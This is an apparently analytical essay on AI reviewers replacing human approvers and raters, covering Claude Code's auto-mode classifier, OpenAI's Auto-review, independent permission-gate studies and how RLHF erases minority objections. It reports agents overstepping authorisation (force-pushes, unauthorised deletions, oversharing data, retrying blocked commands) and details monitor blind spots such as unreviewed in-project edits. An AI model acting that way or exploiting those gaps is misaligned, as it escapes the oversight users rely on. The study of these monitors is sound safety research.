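Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this idea before today's agents existed, in *Trial without Error* (2017). They wanted a program to learn Atari video games without ever making certain moves that they defined as catastrophic. In Pong, the program's paddle must never go near the bottom of the screen. For about four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked the catastrophic moves. A small neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these blocks and took over the blocking.

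The researchers set the Blocker's threshold low, accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. It stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the character can die in more varied ways, it cut deaths to a fiftieth of the unsupervised rate. A few labeling mistakes can do a lot of damage when a model has few objections to learn from. An earlier version of the Blocker did much worse until the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels for its 20,000 training frames, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

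Saunders and colleagues also worked out how the cost of imitation grows as objections become rarer. The time a person must spend watching is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one frame, ρ is the number of frames per catastrophe and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it headed there only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples from a program that careful would have taken 110 days. Anyone watching would have made these objections, so they were rare only across cases, but that alone could make imitation impractical.

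Anthropic and OpenAI give the reviewing language model written rules, so they don't need to collect thousands of examples of actions that people blocked. But without those examples to learn from, nothing ensures that the model objects where people would have.

### What auto mode reviews

According to Anthropic, a classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reviews shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project. Actions that only read files run without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can normally restore earlier versions.

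The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve, or the results of earlier actions, which might contain hostile text. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

When Anthropic also gave the classifier the explanations and results, the classifier missed more dangerous actions. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and results gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages are therefore necessary, even though they can also lead the classifier to allow a dangerous action.

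The review has two stages. In the first, a model is told to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no, without reasoning, on whether to allow the action. If it says yes, the action runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and confirms or withdraws the block. The second stage never examines actions that the first allowed, so it can withdraw objections but can't add any.

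| | False alarm rate (10,000 real actions) | Miss rate (52 real dangerous actions) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms, but also about one in nine of the correct objections. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, it prevents about 780 false alarms for every additional dangerous action it misses. The second stage is therefore worth using unless a miss is more than 780 times as bad as a false alarm, which it might be if the agent is about to delete a company's only backup.

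These miss rates are very uncertain. The 17 percent rate represents about nine of 52 cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. The rise from 6.6 percent comes from only five or six additional misses, so its size is uncertain. Its direction isn't in doubt, because a stage that only withdraws objections can't reduce misses.

Anthropic drew the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or in which it was flagged afterwards. Many of them are therefore objections that a person made at the time. On this evidence, an AI approver loses about one in six such objections, and no other published figure comes as close to measuring this loss. But the cases exclude any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody noticed later, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangers the classifier would catch that people overlook.

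### Seeing the danger but misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that a command would delete something or change shared infrastructure, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program. The classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites a shared copy of the code and can erase other people's work. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one.

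This failure differs from the one premise 3 predicts. Simulated survey respondents lose a minority view because it rarely or never appears in their answers. The classifier identified the reason to object but then disregarded it, so making its verdicts more varied would not address the cause. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The misses fit a pattern suggested by the experiments with simulated customers, in which models readily object to errors but are poor at judging what a person would agree to. That is a serious weakness in an approver, because the person it replaces usually knows what they meant and needs no special expertise to object that "clean up" didn't mean "overwrite". Anthropic writes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

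### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Few people may review that carefully. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed. Auto mode also judged the same commands.

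Anthropic published the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode lost 6 of the 143 human objections, or 4.2 percent, and added 800 that the testers had not made. With so few losses, the true share lost could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 9 percent. If either the tester or auto mode could have stopped a command, recall would have been 89.6 percent, barely above the 89.0 percent for auto mode alone.

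Premise 4 is false for commands like these. Human overseers would not have raised most of the objections, so replacing them gains far more objections than it loses. Most careful reviewers would presumably refuse a clearly dangerous command, so the objection would be rare only because few commands are dangerous. But the human reviewers were inattentive, so few of them objected even when a command was dangerous.

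Fatigue explains only part of this, because testers blocked only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Their rate fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed the same. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong in a test environment. People would probably read more carefully if their own customer database were at risk, though nobody knows how much. The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or auto mode would have blocked a safe one.

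The study provides very little evidence about objections that need private knowledge. Its commands were meant to look dangerous to anyone, and the testers had no history with the environment that could have given them information the classifier lacked. By contrast, switching off an old server that a hospital's night shift still uses looks routine to everyone except a person who knows about the night shift. If nobody has mentioned the night shift to the agent, the classifier has no particular basis for blocking the command. A distracted user who knows about it would still stop the command about one time in seven, if they noticed the problem only as often as the testers noticed theirs. Even a poor human reviewer can therefore be better than a good AI one at raising this kind of objection.

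Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, and found it in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

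### When people do object

People who click through approval prompts can still oversee an agent carefully in other situations. Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of requests to approve a single action, but they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone may reject a plan just to get a different design. But they suggest that users pay attention when the question is about what they want. A plan to retire old servers also gives the user a chance to mention the night shift, which the classifier can take into account once it is in the user's messages.

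Many users had already given up careful review of each command, so auto mode doesn't replace it for them. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. The practitioners also oversaw agents by setting limits in advance, following the work as it happened and checking the result afterwards, which a count of approved prompts doesn't measure.

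People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the task called for, such as phoning the airport or reading bank records to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the seven, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

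This may be because the prompts described each action in plain language and there were only 18 of them. Participants may also have kept reading because more than a third of the actions deserved an objection. An approver who sees one dangerous command among hundreds of safe ones has much less reason to keep reading.

A second group in Yan's experiment had help from an AI filter. It let through 8 of the 11 actions that the task required and referred the other three to the participant, along with all seven actions that went too far. The participants blocked only 53.9 percent of those seven. The difference from the first group may be chance, but the filter clearly didn't help. Even if an AI reviewer refers every action that goes too far, objections are lost when the person deciding approves those actions.

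A third group wrote its own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved so many of the requests that they blocked only about 40 percent of the overreaching actions. Some of these approvals may have been sincere, since a person can be glad that an assistant checked their bank account even though they hadn't asked it to, so the experiment tests missed danger less clearly than Anthropic's does.

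### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent for its agent Codex reviews a smaller share of actions. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files and edit a chosen folder but can't use the network. When Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, a separate model decides whether to allow it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. But auto-review doesn't ask the user about the 713 approved actions, so they lose the chance to object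 to any that only they know are wrong.

Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests from March 2026 that users had approved. Auto-review therefore rarely blocks actions that users would allow, but the sample contains no human refusals, so it can't be used to check whether Auto-review would have refused what users refused. When dangerous requests are rare, an approval rate, like overall accuracy, is also almost useless for measuring how often a reviewer misses them.

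OpenAI's ordinary traffic contained too few dangerous requests to measure recall. If one reviewed request in 1,000 were dangerous, the researchers would have to search about 52,000 to find as many as Anthropic's 52. They therefore used synthetic cases in which an agent goes too far by sending data where it shouldn't, weakening security or doing something irreversible. Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of these cases. In the researchers' tests, more powerful models were better at both recognising risk and working out what the user wanted.

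Synthetic cases may make a reviewer look better than it is, because they contain only the dangers that developers thought of. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, compared with 17 percent of the 52 real cases. Part of that difference may arise because leaks are easier to recognise than overeager clean-ups. Even so, OpenAI's 90.3 percent may not be the recall that users get in practice, and these figures are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies' reviewers.

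### Vaguely worded requests

An independent test of auto mode found a miss rate of 81 percent. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, delete branches, remove stored files or restart services. Some requests named an exact target, while others were vague, such as a remark that a stale job "could use attention". Fixed rules determined what the user had authorised in each request, and they excluded items with similar names that belonged to someone else or to another part of the system.

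The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, but only 160 reached the classifier. The other 93 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. Often the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task and instead edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects.

| | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
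| Not reviewed | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Nearly half of the misses were therefore actions that nobody had assigned the reviewer to check. A developer would fix these by having the classifier check more kinds of actions rather than by improving its judgment.

The results for the actions the classifier reviewed are more worrying. It blocked 30 percent of the unauthorised actions and 32 percent of the authorised ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling whether the user had given permission. Part of the 32 percent comes from a single task in which the agent kept retrying blocked commands. Even so, making the classifier stricter would mostly have produced more false alarms. When the target was a production system instead of a test system, the miss rate fell from 88 to 75 percent, but the false alarm rate rose from 9 to 35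 percent.

Missing information is again a likely cause. The classifier often can't tell who owns a job without the results of the agent's earlier searches, which it doesn't read. Ji and colleagues suspect that it relies on how broad a command looks, since it flagged mass deletions more readily than the deletion of one wrong item. But the pattern was weaker and less regular within each kind of task, so it partly reflects which tasks supplied most of the actions.

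Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81 percent with Anthropic's 17 percent. Their test placed authorised and forbidden targets side by side, which is probably uncommon in ordinary work. An AI model also judged which actions were authorised, though a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether unsaved work exists when a command could discard it.

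The experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether auto mode lost objections that people would have made. The owner of the jobs could have recognised a colleague's job by its name, but the evidence from the 1,053 testers suggests that many owners would not have looked.

### Dangers that the command doesn't show

Sometimes neither the request nor the command reveals the danger. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing temporary files. The command follows instructions stored in a separate file, so in one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another it also deletes the program's source code and history.

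Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and paired each with a safe version that used the same request and command but ran harmless code. Without an approver, 71.6 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7 percent with auto mode. They ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the result may not hold for the version that Anthropic's customers use.

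They then varied what a reviewer built on the same model could read.

| What the reviewer read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects seen in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

In the trial run, the system executed the command in a sealed environment, recorded what changed and restored the original state if the reviewer objected. Without that record, the reviewer could prevent harm only by also blocking most of the harmful commands' safe counterparts. It did raise objections, but it couldn't tell which commands were harmful. Han and colleagues likewise found that supplying missing results improved a reviewer's verdicts on long plans.

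A person who reads only the permission prompt has no more information than the classifier, since both see the same command. An engineer who knows the project might remember what the command does there. The reviewer lacks that knowledge only because nobody has provided it, and a trial run can do so. But a trial run wouldn't reveal the fact about the night shift, because nothing in the project's files changes when a hospital ward loses its server.

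*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested five models as supervisors. Unlike auto mode's classifier, they could read the results of the agent's earlier actions. The models watched recorded runs in which an agent did office work for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could allow it or replace it with another action, but it could make only one replacement per run. Depending on the model, the supervisor stepped in on 59 to 62 of the 62 runs that were heading for failure, and on 1 to 8 of the 25 that were going well. All five models saw the same kind of information, so the experiment can't show how much reading the results helped.

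Yet the supervisors' interventions raised the agent's success rate on the failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and helped the least. It tended to step in early and make the agent look something up, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. An approver can therefore flag nearly every failing run and still not stop the harmful action. Failures were common in this experiment, so it doesn't show how the supervisors would do if only one run in 1,000 went wrong.

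### When permission is written down

Reviewers can avoid misreading consent when the evidence of permission is explicit. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed each of 50 operations in four situations, two where it was permitted and two where it was forbidden. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active but not after the manager has withdrawn it. Because the operation stays the same, a reviewer can't do well just by learning that refunds are risky.

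Two of the eight reviewers made no mistakes on the 160 test cases, but the others varied widely. Nvidia's Nemotron approved 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. Qwen3Guard approved 72, though its makers designed it to detect harmful content, not to check permissions. The best results suggest that AI reviewers can respect clearly stated authorisation. Auto mode's misses mostly involved consent that its classifier had to infer from a casual remark or an earlier approval.

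Jing and colleagues also found that a system can block an action without the reviewer having objected to it. One small model, which had to give its verdict in a detailed format, let none of the 80 forbidden operations through, but it properly refused only 22 of them. In the other 58 cases, the system couldn't read the model's reply and blocked the operation by default. Counting only the prevented operations would therefore give this model perfect recall. The same setup completed only 10 of the 80 permitted operations.

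Adding a second reviewer with a veto can block many permitted requests while preventing few errors. On 1,215 further requests governed by formal access policies, the model Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests. Letting OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard veto its approvals removed that error, but also rejected 171 more of the 767 permitted requests. Whether the veto is worthwhile depends on what the wrongly approved request could have done, which in this case was to let someone view a folder without permission.

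Even when a task states its limits, people and models can disagree about whether an agent exceeded them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) compared an AI judge with a person who labelled 100 agent runs without knowing the judge's verdicts. They agreed in 97 cases on whether the agent had exceeded its authority. In one of the other three, the AI agent was supposed to send a list of performance dates to a booking agent, but also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The person objected to the extra details, while the AI judge classed them as harmless context. Losing this objection may not matter much, but a judge can agree with a person 97 percent of the time and still miss a large share of the person's objections. If the person had objected to only ten of the 100 runs and the judge had missed three of those objections, its miss rate would have been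 30 percent.

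## What happens to a rare objection in training on AI feedback

Training usually removes an objection that only a few raters would raise, even when the labels come from humans. So for these objections, premise 5 is wrong to blame the loss on replacing human raters and to blame training only for making it last. AI labels do more damage when most people would object to a fault but the AI judge keeps missing it. They can also preserve a rare objection if someone has written it down as a rule.

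### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a chatbot is asked for a joke and can answer with A or B. Joke A is funnier but contains an insult that only its targets recognise, so 95 percent of raters prefer A and 5 percent prefer B.

A reward model has to turn such comparisons into a score for each answer. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write as

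P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers. The expression exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Only the gap between the scores matters, and rearranging gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)),

where ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses exp. For 95 percent, the gap is ln 19, or about 2.94. So far the objection has survived, because a gap of 2.94 corresponds to 5 percent of raters and to no other share.

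In practice, the reward model has to infer the gap from many similar comparisons. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that usually at most one person labels each comparison. If several people label each one and the developer keeps only the majority verdict, every label favours A. No finite gap fits unanimous labels, so the gap keeps growing until training stops. Xiao, Shi and colleagues still recommend majority labels, because an answer that would beat every other answer in a majority vote then always gets the highest score. That is a reasonable aim for a chatbot's style, but majority labels discard the 5 percent by design.

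### How training shrinks a small share

The next step trains the chatbot to score well. If only the score counted, the chatbot could drift into strange answers that the reward model overrates, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained chatbot gives answer y, π₀(y) is the same probability for the starting model, and β is the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers the trained chatbot gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically.

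*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof that this quantity is highest when

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training aims at the starting probabilities, tilted towards answers with high scores. The smaller β is, the steeper the tilt.

If the chatbot starts out giving A and B equally often, it ends up giving A 19^(1/β) times as often as B. The table shows how often the trained chatbot would give B, the less popular answer.

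| Penalty weight β | 5% of raters prefer it | 30% prefer it | 45% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.28% | 16% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 6 trillion | 0.02% | 12% |

With a weight of 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' proportions. With a weight of 0.1, B effectively disappears, even though every label came from a person. Both results assume that training reaches its optimum, but developers often stop it earlier. They can also rescale the rewards, so the same β can have different effects in different systems.

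### Preference collapse

How often the trained model gives B also depends on how often the starting model gives it. With a penalty weight of 1 and a starting model that gives B only 1 percent of the time, the trained model gives B 0.05 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this *preference collapse*, in which the model virtually ignores minority preferences. They drew pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model often favoured one answer of the pair almost completely. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a long answer is usually much less probable than a short one.

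Other researchers identify a different cause. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the same term for what happens without any penalty, when the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure comes from maximising the average reward, and the penalty only counteracts it. The two explanations are compatible because the formula contains both the starting probability and the tilt.

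The penalty also does little to protect rare answers. According to *ARMOR* (2026), it penalizes a model for giving answers the starting model would rarely give, but not for dropping answers the starting model did give. For rare answers, this is nearly true. Completely dropping an answer that the starting model gave 1 percent of the time can add as little as 0.01 to the divergence, compared with at least 0.69 for an answer it gave half the time.

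A minority's objections can disappear even earlier, in the reward model. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on comparisons from two groups with different tastes and varied the sizes of the groups. With equal groups, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70 percent of the time. This fell to 49 percent when the first group was twice as large, and to 42 percent when it was ten times as large. At 42 percent, the reward model more often than not gave the higher score to the answer the minority disliked. GPT-4 simulated all the raters, so real minorities might be harder or easier to predict.

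The same paper proves that a single reward model must serve a group imperfectly if the group's preferences are distinctive enough, and that the minimum shortfall grows as the group shrinks. But the group's size enters the proof only as 1 minus its share, which rises from 0.80 to 0.99 as the share falls from 20 to 1 percent. The proof therefore doesn't explain the steep fall in the experiment.

The effect of using AI labels depends on how strong the penalty is. Suppose an AI judge prefers A every time. With a penalty weight of 1, the developer loses the 5 percent that human labels would have kept. With a weight of 0.1, AI labels make no difference, because human labels would have kept nothing either. Even keeping the 5 percent would not help the targets of the insult much, since the chatbot would still insult them 19 times out of 20.

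### Random misses and systematic ones

The outcome is different when an objection is rare because it applies to few cases. Suppose that in a small share of comparisons, one of the two answers recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. Nearly every careful rater would mark that answer down. Suppose also that an AI judge does so 70 percent of the time, and that its misses are random.

The reward gap is then ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the safe answer. The dangerous answer wins 30 percent of the comparisons, so the middle column of the table applies. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the chatbot would give the dangerous answer only 0.02 percent of the time. Training amplifies whichever answer wins most comparisons, so it removes an objection that decides 5 percent of them but makes one that decides 70 percent almost certain to prevail.

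If the judge marks the dangerous answer down in only 45 percent of comparisons, training makes the chatbot more likely to give that answer. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a chatbot that gave the dangerous answer half the time before training would give it 88 percent of the time afterward.

A judge that usually overlooks a fault will still mark it down more than half the time if it otherwise picks at random. For example, if the judge notices the dangerous dose in only 10 percent of comparisons, it marks the dangerous answer down 55 percent of the time. But if the dangerous answer is also more detailed, and so wins 60 percent of the comparisons in which the judge doesn't notice the dose, the judge marks it down only 46 percent of the time. The most worrying faults are therefore those that tend to come with something the judge likes.

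Some judges pass or fail one answer at a time instead of comparing two. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when such a judge makes mistakes. In the terms used for overseers, their result depends on

J = recall − false alarm rate.

Training reduces the share of bad answers if J is positive, increases it if J is negative, and leaves it unchanged on average if J is zero. Training with a judge whose recall is only 10 percent can therefore still reduce bad answers if the judge's false alarm rate is 2 percent, but the improvement is slow. Late in training, halving J roughly doubles the time needed to bring bad answers down to a given level, if the false alarm rate stays the same. In an experiment that added artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python programs, the model's accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign of J, as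 predicted.

This is reassuring about random misses, but the analysis uses one miss rate for all the bad answers to a prompt. Suppose the judge catches every dangerous dose that an answer states outright but none that the reader has to work out from a table. If 70 percent of the dangerous answers state the dose outright, the judge's recall starts at 70 percent. Training then removes those answers, while the ones with doses in tables remain or even become more common. The judge's recall on the remaining dangerous answers is zero, although the judge has not changed. AI judges are prone to this kind of error because they tend to repeat the same mistakes.

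The reward model can cause a similar problem. It learns from answers that the chatbot gave before training, and Lee and colleagues warn that it becomes "stale" as the chatbot's answers change. They instead had the AI judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. When a small model was the judge, people preferred the results to those of the usual method 60 percent of the time. Scoring new answers directly keeps the scores up to date, but it can't correct anything the judge overlooks.

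A judge can object only to faults that appear in the answers it sees. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers, 50,000 comparisons of two answers each will contain only about ten examples from which the reward model can learn the objection. This is true whether people or an AI model label the comparisons.

### Probabilities or verdicts as labels

A developer can record an AI judge's verdict as a one or a zero, or keep the probability behind it. Suppose the judge gives B a 5 percent chance of being the better joke. With one-or-zero labels, A wins every comparison and the judge's doubt is lost. If the developer keeps the probabilities, the reward model learns to score A 2.94 higher than B, the same gap it would learn from a large group of people if 5 percent of them preferred B.

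Lee and colleagues used the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as labels. Because models tend to favour an answer for its position, they repeated the question with the answers swapped and averaged the results. These labels can reflect a rare objection only if the probabilities are accurate, and an assistant's probabilities are often far too concentrated on one option.

The training method must also use the probabilities. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares three versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO treats each label as certain and keeps pushing the chatbot towards the preferred answer. A conservative version stops once the chatbot's implied preference matches the label, such as 95 percent. The paper's own version multiplies the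 push by 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the preferred answer is better. That factor is 0.9 for a 95 percent label, 0.1 for a 55 percent label and zero for an even split.

The paper's version did better than the conservative one in tests with AI-made labels, especially when many labels had only moderate confidence. But it only slows the push for a 95 percent label, so B would still disappear eventually. The conservative version would keep the 5 percent, but it did worse because it reproduces the spread of opinion even when the developer wants the best answer.

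Probability labels also leave out how serious an objection is. If a judge thinks A is the better answer but has an 8 percent chance of being dangerous, the label might favour A by 92 to 8, and training will then favour A. An approver who considers letting a dangerous answer through 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one would block any answer with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. To get the same effect in training, the developer has to build the severity of the harm into the labels or the reward.

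### Writing the objection down

The best argument that AI feedback can protect rare objections comes from Constitutional AI, the 2022 method in which the AI judge applies written principles. Suppose one of the 5 percent persuades the developer to add a principle against jokes that demean a group, even if only members of that group would notice the insult. If the judge now picks B in 90 percent of comparisons, the reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.20, in B's favour. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the chatbot would give B about 99 percent of the time, compared with 0.28 percent if it were trained on the raters' verdicts.

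Most of the benefit comes from the rule, since a developer could also give it to human raters. But people interpret instructions differently, and paying them to relabel the whole dataset is expensive. An AI judge can apply a new rule to all of it at little cost.

The judge still has to recognise the cases the rule covers, which is hard when an insult contains no offensive word. A long list of rules can also weaken each one. Suppose the judge considers one of ten principles at a time, and only one covers the insult, so it looks for the insult in a tenth of comparisons. If A, the insulting response, loses all of those but wins 60 percent of the others because it is funnier, it loses only 46 percent overall, and training favours the insult despite the rule.

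Objections that nobody foresaw are a bigger problem. No one would write a rule about the old server that a hospital's night shift still uses. A general rule against cutting off services that people need would cover it, but only if the judge knew that the night shift used the server. When a type of harm is new, there may be no rule that covers it. A human rater can object without a rule. One such objection would hardly affect training directly, but a developer who reads the rater's comments might turn it into a new rule, which can't happen if all the labels come from AI.

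Someone also has to decide which objections become rules. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2026), criticise Constitutional AI for bypassing human disagreement by fixing its principles in advance. If the people who write the constitution consider an objection unimportant, the method will do nothing to preserve it, however strongly a minority feels about it.

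By 2026, AI feedback had spread well beyond these comparisons. Rad and colleagues note that AI models write more and more of the tests that check programs during training. Like a rule, such a test catches only the faults it was designed to detect. Anthropic still pays people to choose between answers, so they can raise objections that its constitution doesn't cover.

### What happened in trained models

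The comparison by Lee and colleagues, first released in 2023, is still useful evidence about common harms. They used a large version of Google's PaLM 2 as the judge and trained a much smaller one. Training on AI labels raised the share of harmless answers from 64 to 88 percent, while training on human labels raised it to 76 percent. This fits the argument about random misses, since a consistent judge that is right about most common harms can train a model to avoid them better than raters who often disagree.

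The experiment provides little evidence about contested cases. When the researchers checked how well the judge agreed with people about summaries, they used only comparisons in which the human rater was highly confident. This probably excluded many cases where a second rater would have objected. They also tried combining human and AI labels, but found no improvement over human labels alone.

A model usually learns to imitate example answers before it trains on comparisons, and a judge's preferences may reach it mainly through those examples rather than through the judge's labels. Sharma, Keh and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), noticed that researchers often took the examples from GPT-3.5 and the comparisons from the stronger GPT-4. Training on GPT-4's comparisons made models much better at following instructions, but imitating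 GPT-4's answers alone worked as well or better. They didn't study harm, but if a model can learn this much by imitation, it can also learn not to object, even before any human or AI rater has compared two answers.

Ali and colleagues directly tested what happens when a developer discards disagreement. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85 percent of cases. The researchers then trained seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in five ways.

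| How the researchers handled disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | 0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Kept one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority vote did. Part of the advantage may come from having more training data, and the small number of unanimous cases probably explains much of the last result. But averaging, like majority vote, leaves one rating per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation. Majority vote also discards a lone rating of "toxic" that would change an average.

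The raters' background mattered less. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, but training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by only 0.035. These results concern human labels and average toxicity. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so insults it failed to detect would not have counted.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Instead of simply mixing human labels into an AI-labelled set, Xia and colleagues use them to estimate the AI judge's bias and subtract it. People label a small set of comparisons, and the AI judge labels the same set. Training then minimises

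L(large set, AI labels) − [L(small set, AI labels) − L(small set, human labels)],

where L is the training loss, a measure of how badly the chatbot fits the labels. The part in brackets estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. A further adjustment allows for differences between the answers in the two sets.

In the joke example, the AI judge prefers A in 100 percent of comparisons in both sets, while people prefer A in 95 percent of the small set. The correction subtracts 5 points, so the chatbot trains as if people had preferred A in 95 percent of the large set. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the method's results came close to those of training on human labels alone.

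The correction has limited value for rare objections. It restores the 5 percent, but training with a small penalty weight then removes it again, as it would with human labels. The method can help more with systematic misses that most people would catch, but only if the small human-labeled set contains them. If a fault occurs in one comparison in 1,000 and people label 1,000 at random, there is a 37 percent chance that they never see it.

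### Training that protects minority groups

Several methods change the goal of training instead of the labels. Xiao and colleagues (2024) replace the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied answers. In theory, if 5 percent of raters prefer answer B, the chatbot gives B 5 percent of the time, however often the starting model gave it. Their first version made the OPT model produce almost unreadable text, because it also protected meaningless answers. They then limited the protection to answers that the starting model was reasonably likely to give. This reduced the mismatch between the models and the reward model's preferences by 29 to 41 percent, but the guarantee no longer covers answers that were very rare in the starting model.

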